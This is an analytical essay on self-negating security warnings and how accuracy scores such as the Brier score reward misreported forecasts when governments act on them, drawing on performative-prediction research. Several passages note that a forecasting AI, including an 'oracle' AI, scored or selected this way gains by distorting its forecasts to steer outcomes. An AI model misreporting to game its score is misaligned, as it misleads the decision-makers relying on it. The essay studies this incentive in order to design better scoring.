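# Self-negating warnings: judging strategic assessments when governments act on them

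## How a warning can prevent the event it predicts

A self-negating warning prompts a response that prevents the predicted event or makes it less likely. Intelligence services, epidemiologists and doctors all issue such warnings. For all of them, the better a warning works, the less evidence there is afterwards that the danger was real.

Soon after taking command of the Estonian Defence Forces in 2018, General Martin Herem told the chief of military intelligence, "Failure is written into your job description" (Riehle, 2025, *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*). If intelligence raises the alarm, the armed forces prepare and mobilise. If no war follows, people blame intelligence for a false alarm, even though the mobilisation may have deterred the enemy. If intelligence stays silent and a war starts, people call that a failure too.

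*How Estonia's Military Intelligence Secretly Helped Ukraine* (Roonemaa and Epner, 2023) quotes Herem, who describes the failure slightly differently. He imagined the country on a wartime footing for several months, with thousands of people taken away from their ordinary lives and the economy, and then no attack. "We will never know why the war didn't start," he said. Perhaps the enemy never meant to attack, or perhaps the preparations scared it off. Either way, the commander could hardly ask the government to do this again, and that was the failure Herem had in mind. A success that nobody can prove therefore harms the analysts' reputation and also makes the government less willing to respond next time.

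### Terms

The Defense Post's *The Warning Dilemma* describes a smaller case. An informant tells officials that a terrorist network plans to attack a local concert. The officials notify the venue, tighten security and send more police, and no attack comes. This could mean that the tip was wrong or that the police presence worked.

A *warning* is a statement that a harmful event is likely enough to deserve a response, addressed to someone who can respond. *The Warning Renaissance* (Proctor, 2024) quotes a 2017 handbook from the US military's Defense Warning Network, which adds that the message should arrive early enough for the decision-maker to avoid the threat or soften its impact. Proctor, a former senior analyst in that network, also thinks a warning has to persuade, and succeeds only if it brings someone to a distinct decision. On either account, the person who issues a warning, unlike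 someone who forecasts rain, would usually be glad to see the prediction fail.

A *response* is what the recipient of an assessment does because of it, such as posting extra police at the concert. In KCSI's *born to warn*, Bjørn Grønning and Stig Stenslie of the Norwegian Intelligence School also count an informed decision to take no countermeasures as a response. That seems right as a test of whether the warning got through, though such a decision usually leaves the danger unchanged.

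*Policy feedback* is any effect an assessment has on the outcome it describes, through the decisions of its readers. The *no-response risk* is the probability of the event if nobody acts on the warning. For the concert, this is the chance of an attack under ordinary security. A *false alarm* is a warning of an event that would not have happened even without a response. Both no-response risk and false alarms are defined by what would happen if nobody acted. Nobody can observe this once officials have acted, which causes most of the difficulty in judging warnings.

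How hard a warning is to evaluate depends on the response to it, because some responses leave more evidence than others. Grønning and Stenslie describe a Norwegian case in which intelligence warned that Russia wanted to acquire sensitive technology by buying companies. Lawmakers gave the government broad powers to intervene, which it used in March 2021 to stop a Russian purchase of the engine maker Bergen Engines. They also cite the 2006 al-Qaeda plot to bring down transatlantic airliners with liquid explosives, which the UK authorities uncovered and broke up. In both cases, an evaluator can identify what the response stopped.

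Deterrence makes a warning hard to confirm, because an enemy that sees a mobilisation and stays at home may leave no evidence that it had planned to attack. In *Warning Intelligence*, Grabo, an early authority on the subject, makes the general point that a government can rarely prove that a forecast averted a disaster, so successes may go unnoticed even within the government.

Timing also makes successful warnings harder to recognize. Proctor describes a model from the Defense Warning Network in which the room for preventive decisions shrinks as a threat becomes more likely and less ambiguous. A warning can also come too late. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, mentions the last-minute messages about a Japanese attack that reached Pearl Harbor on the morning of 7 December 1941, when effective military action may no longer have been possible. The warnings with the best chance of preventing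 an event therefore tend to come early, when the evidence is weakest. If the event then doesn't happen, such a warning looks just like a false alarm, even if it helped prevent the event.

### What a self-negating warning is not

A warning that prevents a threat resembles a false alarm only on the surface. US intelligence warned that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and President George W. Bush invaded, but the weapons turned out not to exist, so the response had prevented nothing. Grønning and Stenslie use Iraq as their example of a costly false alarm. They observe that a successful warning can also leave the impression that intelligence raised a false alarm and the government wasted its money. In either case, they expect intelligence services to become more cautious about warning and leaders to become less willing to listen.

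Writers agree less about how heavily false alarms count against the people who raise them. One writer Proctor reviews holds that leaders forgive a false alarm much more easily than a failure to warn of something that does happen. Others think either error can do damage, or that repeated false alarms dull everyone's reactions. Herem's worry about asking the government twice fits with this second group.

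A self-fulfilling prophecy is the opposite kind of policy feedback, in which the prediction helps to cause the event. For example, depositors who hear that a bank is about to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. The forecast then looks accurate, though it may have been baseless when it was made.

A government's response to a warning can also provoke the attack it was meant to prevent, if the adversary sees the preparations as a threat and strikes. Ikani writes that Israeli leaders received warning before the Yom Kippur War of 1973 but hesitated to mobilise, partly because it would harm the economy and partly because it might encourage Egypt and Syria to prepare for war. This is evidence of what the leaders feared, but it doesn't establish that mobilisation would have had that effect. If the fear was sound, a government could start a war by acting on a warning, and the analysts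 would get credit for an accurate forecast.

Leaders also ignore some correct warnings. In October 1990 the US National Intelligence Council forecast that Yugoslavia's federal system would be gone within a year and that the country would break up amid ethnic violence. Croatia and Slovenia declared independence the following June. Riehle reports that the estimate had little effect on US policy. Officials were busy with the Soviet Union, some of the most senior ones already considered themselves experts on Yugoslavia, and the Council had concluded that the United States could do little to keep the country together. Colonel Margo Grosberg, the intelligence chief to whom Herem made the remark about failure, told Roonemaa and Epner that Estonian military intelligence saw the 2014 annexation of Crimea coming and raised the alarm at home and in NATO, to almost no effect.

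Ikani notes that conflict researchers call the failure to act on warnings the warning–response gap. When a warning is ignored, the outcome is a fair test of the forecast because nobody acted to change it. But this means that an agency's most clearly correct forecasts will often be warnings that helped nobody.

Acting on a warning does not always prevent the event. In the winter of 2021–22, US intelligence warned that Russia could invade Ukraine, and the Biden administration accepted the warning and acted on it, but Russia still invaded. Ikani counts this as a warning success. A former Defense Intelligence Agency officer, in an opinion piece for The Cipher Brief, agrees that the warning was right but faults governments for holding back the most consequential sanctions, and much of the lethal aid, until after the invasion. The two disagree less than they seem to, because Ikani judges how its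 intended audience received the warning, while the former officer judges what governments did with it.

The same opinion piece calls its subject the "Warning Paradox", meaning that intelligence foresees an event but institutions fail to act in time. Other writers describe nearly the opposite situation as a paradox. Ikani quotes McCarthy (1994) as writing that "most successful warnings appear to be false alarms", because they give leaders time to avert or deter the threat. Riehle, crediting the intelligence scholars Richard Betts and Stephen Marrin, calls this a self-negating prophecy. McCarthy's paradox, in which the predicted event never happens, is the one that matters here. His "most" is hard to take literally because, for Grabo's reason, nobody can count the cases.

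### Scoring a forecast

The effect of a self-negating warning on a forecaster's accuracy record can be measured with the *Brier score*, the usual measure for probability forecasts, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it stays dry. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time without knowing anything about the weather.

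*Calibration* is the agreement, across many forecasts, between the stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on 100 days and it rains on about 80 of them, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level.

The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that a forecaster does best on average by reporting true beliefs, provided the report does not affect the outcome. A line of algebra shows why. If the event has probability *p* and the forecaster reports *r*, the expected score is

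*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The term *p*(1 − *p*) comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, which a rain forecaster cannot change. The term (*r* − *p*)² is the penalty for reporting something other than *p*, and it is zero only when *r* equals *p*. The forecaster therefore scores best by honestly reporting *p*. This argument assumes that *p* stays fixed whatever *r* the forecaster chooses. The assumption holds for rain but fails for a warning that a government acts on, because changing *r* can change *p*.

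Suppose an attack has a 70% chance of happening if the government does nothing and a 10% chance if it responds. The government responds whenever the reported risk is at least 50%. An analyst works out the no-response risk correctly and reports 70%. The government responds, and the chance of an attack falls to 10%. The analyst's expected Brier score is then

0.1 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.9 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.009 + 0.441 = 0.45.

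A colleague who writes 50% on every report without opening any files scores 0.25, which makes the colleague a much better forecaster by this measure.

If the government had ignored the analyst, the same report would have earned an expected score of 0.21 and beaten the colleague's. The analysis is equally good in both cases, and only the government's behaviour differs. The colleague's better-scoring report also doesn't make the country any safer. Under this government's rule, a report of 50% triggers the response too, so the risk is 10% whichever of the two the government listens to.

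Checking calibration works no better. Suppose an analyst correctly estimates a 70% chance of attack without a government response in each of a hundred situations, and the government responds every time. About ten attacks happen, so an auditor who expected seventy concludes that the analyst exaggerates wildly. Yet if the response never provokes an attack, it prevented about sixty, and about thirty of the situations would have stayed quiet anyway. By the strict definition, those thirty warnings were false alarms, even though the analyst had the risk right. The auditor sees ninety quiet cases and cannot tell from the score which were prevented attacks and which were false alarms.

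The example is simplified. Real governments do not respond at a fixed threshold, and no one gives analysts exact probabilities like 70% and 10%. But the same result requires only that a reader takes the warning seriously and that the response works. Analysts who know they will be graded this way have a reason to slant their reports. The problem also contributes to a long dispute over whether anyone can measure the accuracy of intelligence at all.

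The same arithmetic applies to an AI system whose strategic advice a government follows. Developers who train or select such a system on its Brier scores would penalise it for giving an honest forecast of 70%, and the penalty would grow as the government's responses became more effective.

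## How accuracy scores can reward the wrong forecast

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) contrasted predictions about nature with predictions about people. Predicting the return of Halley's comet doesn't affect its orbit, but a rumour that a sound bank is insolvent can ruin the bank. The essay is about prophecies that make themselves true. Merton discussed the opposite only in a footnote, where he described a "suicidal prophecy" as one that changes people's behaviour so much that it fails to come true.

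The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic theory and statistics alone could not make economic forecasting possible, because a forecast changes the thing it describes. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of research on forecasts that influence their own targets, recounts his argument.

### When a public forecast can still be correct

Grunberg and Modigliani replied in 1954 with *The Predictability of Social Events*, which studied the price of a commodity whose suppliers react to a published price forecast. The same year, Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, where voters may shift toward the predicted winner or the predicted loser. All three argued that a forecaster can, in principle, allow for the reaction and publish a number that proves correct once people react.

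A forecaster reports a probability *p* that an event will happen. After people have read the report and reacted, the probability of the event is *f*(*p*). A *fixed point* is a forecast that is still correct after people react, so that *f*(*p*) = *p*.

If *f* is continuous, meaning that small changes in the report never make the risk jump, it has at least one fixed point. On a graph with the report along the bottom and the resulting risk up the side, *f* is a curve, and the report equals the risk along the diagonal. Risk always lies between 0 and 1, so the curve can't be below the diagonal at a report of 0 or above it at a report of 1. Because the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast is correct wherever it does. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which the 1954 papers used, extends this result to forecasts of many quantities at once. When warnings only ever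 reduce the risk, the curve slopes downwards and meets the diagonal exactly once.

In the threshold example from the previous section, the risk of attack is 70% unless the government responds, which cuts it to 10%. The government responds to any report of at least 50%, so those reports lead to a risk of 10% and lower reports lead to a risk of 70%. No report matches the risk it leads to, which means the example has no fixed point. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a more extreme example about Covid-19. Policymakers impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many infections is above one half. Distancing always prevents the infections, and without it they always happen. Any forecast is therefore wrong, a situation sometimes called the prophet's dilemma.

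The essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* presents such cases as a paradox in which the correct forecast changes whenever someone makes one. A reader replied that this happens only when the reaction is discontinuous, and that a prediction of, say, degrees of warming will normally have a fixed point. The reader is right about the mathematics, but governments often face yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to mobilise or close schools, so a jump in *f* is less unusual for warnings than for prices. Uncertainty about where the threshold lies would smooth the curve somewhat, because the chance of a response would then rise gradually instead of jumping.

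Even where a fixed point exists, a forecaster may be unable to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know every equation in the model, including how far suppliers will believe the forecast. A different degree of belief gives a different fixed point. An intelligence analyst would likewise need to predict both what the enemy will do and how the government will react to each number the analyst might write. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, weakened the optimistic result further by finding that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist in a general model of an economy under uncertainty. This holds even when the economy is otherwise well behaved, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

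*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives a more hopeful answer. It proves that a learning algorithm can find randomised forecasts that are calibrated on a list of tests chosen in advance, even if the reaction changes abruptly at some forecast value. In the threshold example, suppose an analyst randomly reports 49% in 66 cases out of 100 and 50% in the other 34. The country defends itself only when the report is 50%, so the analyst's random choice decides when it does so. Attacks follow 70% of the 49% reports and 10% of the 50% reports, which makes about 50 attacks in all. An auditor who groups all reports near 50% will find excellent calibration, but one who separates the 49s from the 50s will find that both are badly wrong.

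A fixed point can also mislead readers who don't know that it already allows for the response to it. The essay on catastrophic risks describes a worry among climate scientists that if a forecast already allows for people's efforts to cut emissions, it might weaken the concern behind those efforts. A conditional forecast, described in the next section, avoids this by giving the risk with and without a response.

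### What a forecaster gains by misreporting

Suppose now that the analyst knows how the government will react and wants the lowest expected Brier score. The threshold example gives these results.

| Report | Government responds? | Risk of attack afterwards | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No | 70% | 0.570 |
| 49% | No | 70% | 0.254 |
| 50% | Yes | 10% | 0.250 |
| 70% | Yes | 10% | 0.450 |

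If the analyst lowers the reported probability from 70% to 49%, the government does not respond and the probability of an attack stays at 70%, but the analyst's expected score improves from 0.45 to about 0.254. On this measure, an analyst who conceals a likely attack from the government scores far better than one whose warning prevents it.

A report of 50% scores very slightly better than 49% and does set off the response, so a perfectly calculating analyst would choose it. The two scores are this close because the government's threshold is exactly 50%. If the threshold were 60%, a report of 59% would score about 0.222, which is better than the 0.34 for the lowest report that triggers a response, so concealment would clearly be the best strategy. If the threshold were 30%, the best report would be 30%, which triggers the response and scores 0.13. In this example, a government that demands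 strong evidence before it acts gives its analysts a reason to report a probability just below its threshold.

The algebra explains the pattern. If the report is *p* and the risk that follows is *f*(*p*), the expected Brier score is

*f*(*p*)(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *f*(*p*))*p*² = *p*² + *f*(*p*)(1 − 2*p*).

When the report is below 50%, the term (1 − 2*p*) is positive, so the forecaster does better if the event becomes less likely. Above 50% the reverse is true, so a forecaster who has publicly called an attack probable has an incentive to want it to happen.

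Smooth reactions produce a milder form of the same incentive. Suppose *f*(*p*) = 0.3 − 0.25*p*. The risk is 30% without a response, and every ten points of reported risk prompt precautions that cut the real risk by two and a half points. The fixed point is 24%, because 0.3 − 0.25 × 0.24 = 0.24. An analyst who reports 24% will be exactly right and earn an expected score of 0.1824.

But the analyst can get a better score by overstating the risk. Putting this *f* into the formula gives an expected score of 1.5*p*² − 0.85*p* + 0.3, which is lowest at *p* = 0.85/3, or about 28%. The risk after that report is about 23%, and the expected score is 0.1796. Overstating the risk by about five points improves the score because the higher forecast leads the government to do more to prevent the event, and a rarer event is easier to predict.

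In this example, the exaggeration makes the country slightly safer. With a graver threat, the score rewards understating the danger instead. If *f*(*p*) = 0.9 − 0.25*p*, the fixed point is 72%, but the best-scoring report is about 68%, and the risk that follows is about 73%. Understatement improves the expected score because it makes a probable attack still more probable, and therefore easier to predict. So when warnings reduce the risk, the Brier score encourages forecasters to exaggerate small dangers and understate large ones.

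In both examples the size of the distortion follows from setting the derivative of the expected score to zero:

*p* − *f*(*p*) = *f*′(*p*) × (*p* − ½),

where *f*′(*p*) is the slope of the reaction. The error is the slope multiplied by the distance of the report from 50%. In the first example this is −0.25 × (0.283 − 0.5), or about 5.4 percentage points. The error disappears only if the report has no influence at the margin or the best report happens to be exactly 50%.

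### How far a better scoring rule helps

The Brier score is one of many proper scoring rules, so a different one might remove the problem. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, looked for one. They considered both human experts and "oracle" AI systems, which make predictions but don't pursue goals of their own. They count a report as honest if it matches what the expert believes will happen once the report is out, and they call such a report a fixed point.

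They first show that no strictly proper scoring rule makes an accurate forecast score best under every government reaction. A rule is strictly proper if only an honest report gets the best expected score when reports have no influence. A fixed point is a forecast that matches the risk after the government has reacted to it. For any such rule and any fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a reaction under which that fixed point is the only one, yet another report scores better. This holds even when the risk always changes by less than the report does.

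Such cases are also the norm. With a smooth rule and a reaction drawn at random from a broad family of smooth functions, the probability that a best-scoring report is also a fixed point is zero, leaving aside reports of exactly 0 or 1. As in the formula above, honesty is optimal only if the marginal gain from influencing the event is zero at exactly the honest report, which would be a coincidence.

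Oesterheld and colleagues bound the size of these errors using *L*, the most that the risk can move for each unit of change in the report. Under the Brier score with two outcomes, the best-scoring report differs from the true risk by at most *L* times the report's distance from 50%. If *L* is 0.25, the error can't exceed 12.5 percentage points. In the two smooth examples, the error equals the bound for the report. A second bound, on the report's distance from the fixed point, is the first divided by 1 − *L*, so it works only when *L* is below 1. If a government acts at a sharp threshold, *L* is not finite and neither bound applies.

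They did find a remedy for forecasts with two outcomes. For any limit on the forecaster's influence and any tolerance for error, they can design a proper scoring rule whose best reports fall within that tolerance. The rule uses exponential functions, and its stakes vary enormously from one probability to another. By their formula, with *L* = 1 and a tolerated error of 0.01, an inaccuracy near two-thirds is penalized about 130,000 times as heavily as the same inaccuracy near one-half. They compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy in one range and a few cents in another. They also prove that the stakes must grow exponentially under any rule that achieves the tolerance. Their proof shows that such a rule is possible, but a contract based on it would be strange.

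Even this remedy fails when there are three or more outcomes. For any proper scoring rule, there are reactions that leave the best-scoring report with some minimum error, and for small *L* that minimum grows in proportion to *L*. Few strategic warnings concern only two outcomes. An analyst may, for example, have to distinguish between no attack, a limited incursion and a full invasion.

Simulations of forecasters who choose the report with the best expected Brier score give a sense of how large the errors are in typical cases. In the two-outcome simulations, the influence was always self-fulfilling or absent, so they provide little direct evidence about warnings that reduce risk. The five-outcome simulations drew linear reactions at random, and 948 of 1,000 runs finished. The distance between the forecaster's report and the true probabilities averaged 0.100, with a median of 0.076. Overstating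 one outcome by seven percentage points and understating another by seven gives a distance of about 0.1. The location of the fixed point affected the error more than the strength of the influence did. These are toy models, and nobody knows how closely real governments resemble them, but errors of this size would matter to anyone deciding whether to mobilise.

### Auditing the report instead of scoring it

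Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, replaces proper scores with a different reward for the forecaster. Chan considers two ways a forecast can influence the outcome. It can move the true probability towards the forecast, as when a forecast of inflation makes people buy early. A confident forecast can also pull the probability back towards 50%, as when supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win stay at home.

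Chan shows that proper scoring rules reward misreporting under both kinds of influence, unless the true probability is exactly 0, 0.5 or 1. Adding a penalty for failing an audit reduces the misreporting but doesn't end it. For example, under the first kind of influence, a true probability of 70% might move a quarter of the way towards whatever the expert reports. By Chan's formula, the report with the best expected Brier score is then 80%. A moderate audit penalty lowers it to about 73%, and larger penalties bring it closer to 70%, but no finite penalty makes it exactly 70%.

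Chan's solution is to pay the expert a fixed amount whatever happens and to rely on the audit alone. An expert who reports the true probability has no chance of failing the audit, and the chance rises as the report moves away from that probability. Since the pay no longer depends on the event, the expert gains nothing by influencing it. The expert can do better only by reducing the risk of failing the audit, and so reports the truth. Unlike the exponential rules, this resembles an ordinary job, with a salary and a penalty for dishonest work.

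It assumes a great deal about the audit, though. The chance of detection depends on the gap between the report and the true probability, so the auditor must in effect know something about the true probability, and Chan concedes that an inaccurate forecast may sometimes look just as plausible as an accurate one. An auditor with access to an analyst's drafts and sources could probably catch an analyst who believed 70% and wrote 49%, but would have a much harder time catching one who believed 49% through carelessness. Chan's expert also knows the true probability from the start, so the model leaves out the work of finding it, which is most of an analyst's job. Chan also says it is unclear how to impose an audit cost on an algorithm.

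Chan and Oesterheld's group also define an honest report differently. Chan means the probability before the forecast has any effect, while Oesterheld's group means the probability afterwards. In the first smooth example, these are 30% and 24%. A government deciding whether to act needs the 30%, the no-response risk, but the event will happen about 24% of the time if the analyst publishes the fixed point. An evaluator has to decide which number the analyst was supposed to give before choosing a rule to reward honesty.

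### Accurate forecasts that do harm

Even a forecaster who doesn't want to manipulate anyone can earn a good accuracy record by doing harm. The clearest demonstration comes from medicine. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023), van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues studied statistical models that guide treatment by predicting patients' outcomes.

Their main example is a hypothetical medical centre that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. It decides to treat only those likely to live longest, and it builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose the treatment are the ones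 it would have helped. They then die even sooner, which makes the model's predictions look more accurate.

In an invented example, half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 80% of these survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of the patients with fast-growing tumours, 50% survive with treatment and 30% without. The AUC, a common measure of a model's accuracy, is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who survives above a randomly chosen patient who dies, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. While the centre treats everyone, the AUC is about 0.66. After the centre adopts the model and stops treating fast-growing tumours, 20 more of every 100 patients with these tumours die within six months, and the AUC rises to 0.75.

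The medical counterpart of a self-negating warning is a model that identifies high-risk patients for a treatment nobody received before. If the treatment works, it prevents many of the predicted heart attacks, and the model's AUC falls. In the simple setting that van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse, a fall in AUC then means that the model has helped and a rise means that it has done harm. The reverse is true if doctors previously treated everyone and now treat only the high-risk patients. An evaluator therefore can't tell from the change in AUC whether the model helped without knowing what doctors did before. The setting has just one yes-or-no patient characteristic, and the earlier policy was to treat everyone or no one, so the rule won't apply directly to a hospital or a defence ministry, but it does show that good accuracy after deployment doesn't establish benefit.

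They also show that if a model is well calibrated on historical data and stays so after doctors start using it, it was useless for the doctors' decisions, because using it changed nobody's risk. By the same reasoning, if an analyst estimates the risk of attack without a government response, and those estimates still match how often attacks occur after the government has acted on them, the government's responses did not change the risk.

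Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. In their example, the published forecast affects the chance of a run, and there are three fixed points, 10%, 60% and 90%, at which the forecast would be correct if published. The expected Brier score at a fixed point is *p*(1 − *p*), so the 10% and 90% forecasts both score 0.09, even though the bank would probably survive only under the first. Perdomo proves more generally that a forecaster can pass every calibration test and still have the worst expected squared error of any forecaster in the comparison, once we account for how each forecaster influences events.

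### Forecasters who are not trying to win

The theorems on misreporting describe an expert who knows exactly how readers will react and chooses the report with the best expected score. Few analysts fit that description, because many would be ashamed to distort a warning to improve their score, and most couldn't calculate the gain.

In the smooth example, analysts couldn't discover this from experience either. Reporting 28% instead of 24% improves the expected score by less than 0.003, while individual scores vary with a standard deviation of about 0.18, so it would take tens of thousands of forecasts to notice the difference. In the threshold case, the gap between 0.45 and 0.254 is large enough to show up within a dozen or so warnings, so an analyst can learn without any mathematics that alarming reports end in embarrassment.

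Forecasters who report what they have seen can reach a fixed point without aiming for it. Oesterheld and colleagues study procedures in which the forecaster treats the latest risk as given, reports it, observes the new risk and then reports that. With *f*(*p*) = 0.3 − 0.25*p*, an analyst who starts at 30% next reports 22.5%, then about 24.4%, then 23.9%, and soon settles at 24%. Oesterheld and colleagues also find that prediction markets end up close to fixed points if each trader is too small to move the price much. In these cases nobody has an incentive to manipulate the event, and the forecasts are roughly correct.

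If the government responds only when the forecast exceeds a threshold, the same honest procedure never settles on a stable forecast. The analyst reports 70%, the government responds, and attacks become rare. The analyst then reports 10%, the government relaxes, attacks return, and the analyst goes back to 70%. Every forecast is sincere but wrong. Perdomo's randomised forecasts would pass the calibration tests even here, but the algorithm has to learn from many comparable cases. With a hundred cases and a single test, the sampling term in Perdomo's bound is still about 17 percentage points at 95% confidence, and few governments face a hundred comparable crises.

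Scores can also distort forecasts through selection, without any analyst intending it. Suppose a government responds only to reports of at least 60%, and two analysts handle separate sets of cases in which the risk without a response is 70%. One judges the risk correctly and reports 70%. The other is timid and sincerely believes the risk is 55%. The government's response to the first analyst's warnings lowers the risk to 10%, so that analyst's average score is 0.45. The second analyst's reports prompt no response, so the risk stays at 70% and the average score is about 0.23, which is better because lower scores are more accurate. An agency that promotes its best scorers will promote the timid analyst, and after enough rounds its senior staff will be people who sincerely underestimate threats. The same selection can happen when developers choose between AI models by their scores on resolved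 outcomes.

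## Writing a warning as a conditional forecast

An analyst who puts the chance of an attack at 70% may mean the chance if nobody acts, or the chance after the government does whatever the analyst expects it to do. A *plain forecast* like this one is a single probability for an event, with no stated response. A *conditional forecast* is a set of probabilities for the event, one for each response the government might choose. For the attack in the earlier sections, it would be 70% if the government does nothing and 10% if it responds. Boeken and colleagues note that climate scientists already publish conditional forecasts when they project global temperatures under several scenarios for air pollution.

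The essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends conditional forecasts because they let a forecaster warn of a danger and still be accurate. Such a forecast gives one figure for inaction, which is the warning, and another for action, which should hold if the warning works. Conditional forecasts can also clear up disagreements. An analyst who reports 70% and one who reports 10% may agree about the enemy and differ only about what their own government will do. The essay suggests that some of the large gaps between estimates of AI risk arise this way. It also cites Stefan Schubert's term *sleepwalk bias*, the tendency to underestimate how far societies will adapt to a danger.

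### Defining the event and the responses

The warning "an attack is likely" is too vague to check. An analyst could replace it with a precise question and a short table. In this invented example, the question is whether at least 500 of a neighbour's regular soldiers will cross the border without permission between 15 April and 30 June.

| What the government does by 15 April | Chance of an attack |
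|---|---|
| Keeps its forces at their present readiness | 70% |
| Calls up two reserve brigades | 30% |
| Calls up all its reserves | 10% |

The figure of 500 soldiers prevents a later argument about whether a border skirmish counts, and the closing date stops the analyst from answering "not yet" indefinitely. The response needs a deadline too, since a mobilisation that begins in June can't have prevented an attack in May. Someone other than the analyst or the ministry should decide which row applies, because both may have reasons to dispute the choice afterwards. The table still has gaps, since it gives no forecast for partial responses, such as the ministry calling up one brigade.

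Being vague about the government's response does more harm than being vague about the event, because the forecast can then influence the details of the response and so change the outcome. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives the example of a professor who asks for a prediction about each nearby restaurant without specifying the dish. A prediction that the professor won't enjoy a restaurant may lead the professor to order something cheap there, which affects how good the meal is.

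The same thing happens if the analyst merges the last two rows of the table into "mobilises". If the analyst forecasts a 10% risk after mobilisation, the ministry relaxes and calls up only two brigades, so the real risk is 30%. If the analyst forecasts 30%, the ministry is alarmed and calls up everyone, so the real risk is 10%. Both forecasts are wrong even though they are conditional, and keeping the two rows separate solves the problem.

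### When conditioning restores a correct forecast

Boeken and colleagues show that a conditional forecast can be correct in the Covid-19 example from the previous section, where every plain forecast turns out wrong. The forecaster reports that many infections are certain without social distancing and impossible with it. Policymakers choose distancing, and infections stay low, as forecast.

The forecast still influences what policymakers choose, but it no longer changes the risk of each choice. Boeken and colleagues call this property *forecast-invariance*. Once we know what policymakers chose, also knowing what the forecaster reported doesn't help us predict the outcome.

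Forecast-invariance holds if the forecast affects the outcome only through the response, and the response and the outcome share no hidden cause. Boeken and colleagues also prove a kind of converse. If we know only which things can influence which, we can be sure that a correct conditional forecast exists only when both conditions hold. Otherwise one may still exist in a particular case, but for some possible reactions to the forecast there is no correct one. They concede that forecast-invariance may be hard to justify in practice, and there are good reasons to doubt it in security work.

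A warning can change the risk it forecasts even if the government does nothing, because an adversary may read it. Suppose a newspaper reports that the ministry's analysts see a 70% chance of attack if the country does nothing. The neighbour, having lost the advantage of surprise, might call off the attack or bring it forward before any reserves arrive. The risk if the government does nothing would then no longer be 70%. Allies, banks and local commanders who raise readiness without orders can also affect the outcome.

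An analyst can account for some of these effects by adding them to the list of responses. The table would then have one set of rows for a warning the government publishes and another for a warning it keeps secret. This works less well for leaks and spies, because the evaluator may never find out that the adversary saw the warning.

Secret evidence causes a different problem, because it can influence the government's response and also indicate the risk of attack. Suppose half of all crises are serious and half are bluffs, and the ministry has a secret source that reveals which is which. In a serious crisis, the risk of attack is 80% if the government does nothing and 20% if it mobilises. In a bluff, the risks are 10% and 2%. An analyst without the source can only average the two cases, and correctly forecasts a 45% risk without mobilisation and 11% with it.

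Mobilisation would cut the risk of attack by at least three-quarters in every crisis. But the ministry mobilises only in serious crises, so attacks follow 20% of its mobilisations and 10% of its decisions to do nothing. This record makes it look as if mobilisation doubles the risk and the analyst got both numbers wrong.

The analyst can't solve this by forecasting 20% and 10% to match the record, because a ministry that believed those numbers would stop mobilising. The record also depends on the forecasts. If a more alarming report led the ministry to mobilise during bluffs too, the attack rate after mobilisation would fall from 20% to 11%.

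The problem disappears if the analyst knows about the evidence and includes it in the forecast, and Boeken and colleagues extend their results to this case. *Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2020) uses a similar arrangement, in which the decision-maker holds private evidence and the expert writes a separate recommendation and prediction for each thing the evidence might show. Our analyst would write "80% and 20% if your source confirms the order to attack, 10% and 2% if not". To do this, the analyst needs some idea of what the ministry might know, which a secretive ministry may not want to give.

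Boeken and colleagues also mention making plain forecasts over periods so short that new policies have little time to affect the numbers. Bracher and colleagues did this for Covid-19 in Germany and Poland. The approach is poorly suited to warnings, which are useful only if there is time to act on them.

### The untested branch

Even when both conditions hold, a conditional forecast is hard to score. In the original example the analyst reports a 70% risk without a response and a 10% risk with one. The government responds, so an evaluator can score only the 10%. The expected Brier score is

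0.1 × (0.1 − 1)² + 0.9 × (0.1 − 0)² = 0.081 + 0.009 = 0.09.

The same analysis scored 0.45 as a plain forecast of 70%, so a conditional forecast keeps the analyst from getting a worse score for a warning that worked.

But the 70% can't be checked against an outcome, because the government responded. It is an *untested branch*, the part of a conditional forecast that concerns a response nobody chose. If the analyst had written 99% instead, the government would still have responded and the expected score would still have been 0.09. The untested number is also the forecast risk if the government did not respond, which was the main reason it acted.

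An analyst who fears blame for a missed attack more than blame for a false alarm can overstate how likely an attack would be without a government response. A service that wants a bigger budget can do the same. If the government responds, the exaggeration won't hurt the service's measured accuracy, because no outcome will show that the estimate was too high.

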